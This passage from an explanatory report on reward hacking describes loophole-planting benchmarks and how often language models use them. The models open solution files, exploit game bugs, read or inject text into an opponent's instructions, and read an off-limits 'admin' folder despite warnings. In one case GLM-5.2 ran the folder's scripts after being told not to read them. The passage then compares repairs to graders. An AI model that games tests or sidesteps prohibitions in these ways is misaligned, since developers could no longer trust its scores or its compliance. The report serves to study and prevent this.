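Another way to study exploitation is to build a loophole into a task and count how often models use it. Roth, Samanta and colleagues did this in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (May 2026), using text games such as Wordle. They gave each model access to a simulated file system and planted four kinds of loophole. One was a file containing the solution. Another was a bug in the game's visible source code. In Wordle, this bug completed a guess that was too short with letters from the secret word. In two-player games, one file revealed the opponent's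 instructions and another let the model insert text into what the opponent read.

Roth and colleagues tested 12 models on 21 games and measured the share of three-game sequences in which a model used a loophole at least once. A program flags the use of a loophole as it happens, so the result doesn't depend on a judge.

| Loophole | Average rate | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution file | 12.7% | 0% | 56.3% |
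| Bug in the game | 34.8% | 8% | 50% |
| Reading the opponent's instructions | 17.5% | 0% | 60% |
| Inserting text for the opponent | 3.8% | 0% | 31.4% |

The overall average was 17.2%. GPT-5.4 never opened the solution file but exploited the bug in 28% of sequences, so a low rate for one loophole did not guarantee a low rate for another. In separate experiments, most models used loopholes more often when the games were harder. Forbidding hacks reduced the rates but did not eliminate them.

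The flags record what a model did but don't show why it did it. The instructions for the main comparison did not forbid opening other files, and Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a model might open one out of curiosity or trigger a bug by accident. In some of the published reasoning, however, models recognise a bug and decide to exploit it.

In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (August 2026), Roth, Bercovich and Efroni applied the method to 89 programming and command-line tasks. They copied each task's reference solution and tests into a folder named "admin" and monitored every access to those files. Five models attempted the tasks with increasingly specific warnings. The table gives the share of completed runs in which a model accessed the planted files.

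| Model | No warning | Avoid any vulnerability | Avoid an information leak | Don't open solutions or tests | Don't read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

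For every model, the two most specific warnings worked much better than the most general one. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro used the planted files more often with a general warning than with none. Developers can write specific warnings only about loopholes they already know of, so the most general warning is the more realistic test. Every model still used the planted files in at least 11% of runs with that warning.

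The rates without a warning are harder to interpret because some models may not have known that the folder was off limits. Roth and colleagues say a notice in the folder indicated that agents should not explore it, but the notice's published text only explains what the files are for.

This method monitors only the planted files, so a model that cheats in some other way counts as honest, and the measured rates are lower limits. Results on one kind of loophole also predict little about others. Among four models that Roth and colleagues compared on several benchmarks, GLM-5.2 used the planted files most often but cheated least on *ImpossibleBench*, where a model can pass the tests only by violating the task's specification. Even a rate of zero in 88 runs is statistically compatible with a true rate of about 3%.

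A developer could plant a similar trap in a ranking task by leaving a file that names the confirmed cause where the model's tools can reach it. If the trap remains during training, rollouts that open the file should receive zero reward, because otherwise GRPO would reinforce the behaviour the trap is meant to measure.

### Comparing repairs

Once a developer has found an exploit, the most direct repair is to change the formula so that the exploit no longer raises the reward. Arunkumar and colleagues tested an exact grader and a recall-only grader, which differed in ignoring precision. The model trained with the recall-only grader did clearly worse than the ones trained with the exact grader. This is good evidence for counting wrong entries, although it comes from unordered explanations. ThinkFL's change from reciprocal rank to a linear score is much weaker evidence, because Zhang and colleagues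 changed other parts of the training at the same time. If a new formula penalizes wrong entries too heavily, the model may omit plausible suspects that an engineer would want to check.

A penalty reduces the reward for an exploit but leaves the original incentive in place. Its effect varies between models. Tarek and Beheshti's penalties clearly reduced rule violations for Qwen, but Llama's violations rose on one of the two benchmarks. A penalty can also push a model towards a new shortcut, such as the single gene names in the gene project.

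Like a penalty, a prompt rule against one action can leave a similar action open. After Roth and colleagues told GLM-5.2 not to read the contents of the folder, the model ran the scripts inside it, and its reasoning treated running them as different from reading them.

Replacing the judge or its instructions helps when the old judge accepted answers it should have rejected. In the medical experiment by Taveekitworachai and colleagues, training with the full judge instructions led to almost twice the test MRR of training with the short ones. But a new judge has its own weaknesses. If the new judge also measures the result, the developer can't tell whether the exploit has disappeared or only changed into a form this judge accepts.

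Stopping training early doesn't fix the grader or undo bad habits the model has already learned, but it limits the damage. Verma's search agent, for example, was clearly more accurate at step 500 than at step 1,000, even though its reward was lower at step 500. However, a temporary setback can look like the start of an exploit. The drop in recall during ThinkFL's second stage reversed within 100 steps, and a rule that stopped training at the first large drop would have prevented that recovery.

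Moya and colleagues propose auditing accepted answers for correctness and using the results to correct the training update. If the correction is strong enough to outweigh the faulty reward, it makes wrong answers that the grader accepts less likely and correct answers more likely. Their experiments, including one with a language model, support this even when they audited only some of the answers. The guarantee applies only to the current policy, so the developer has to keep auditing as the model changes.

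If the test set shows exactly which comparison a ranked-list grader gets wrong, changing the formula is usually the best first step. If the fault lies in a judge's decisions, a new formula can't fix it, and the developer needs better instructions or audits. After any repair, the developer should add the exploit to the test set, rerun all the tests and repeat a short training run, since the new grader may reward a different shortcut.

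The held-out measure can also overstate accuracy if a developer uses it to choose a model. Suppose a developer compares 20 equally good versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 50%, on 100 cases. If their errors were independent, the highest-scoring version would score about 59% by luck. The developer can avoid this error by keeping a final set of cases and using it only once, after choosing the grader and the model.
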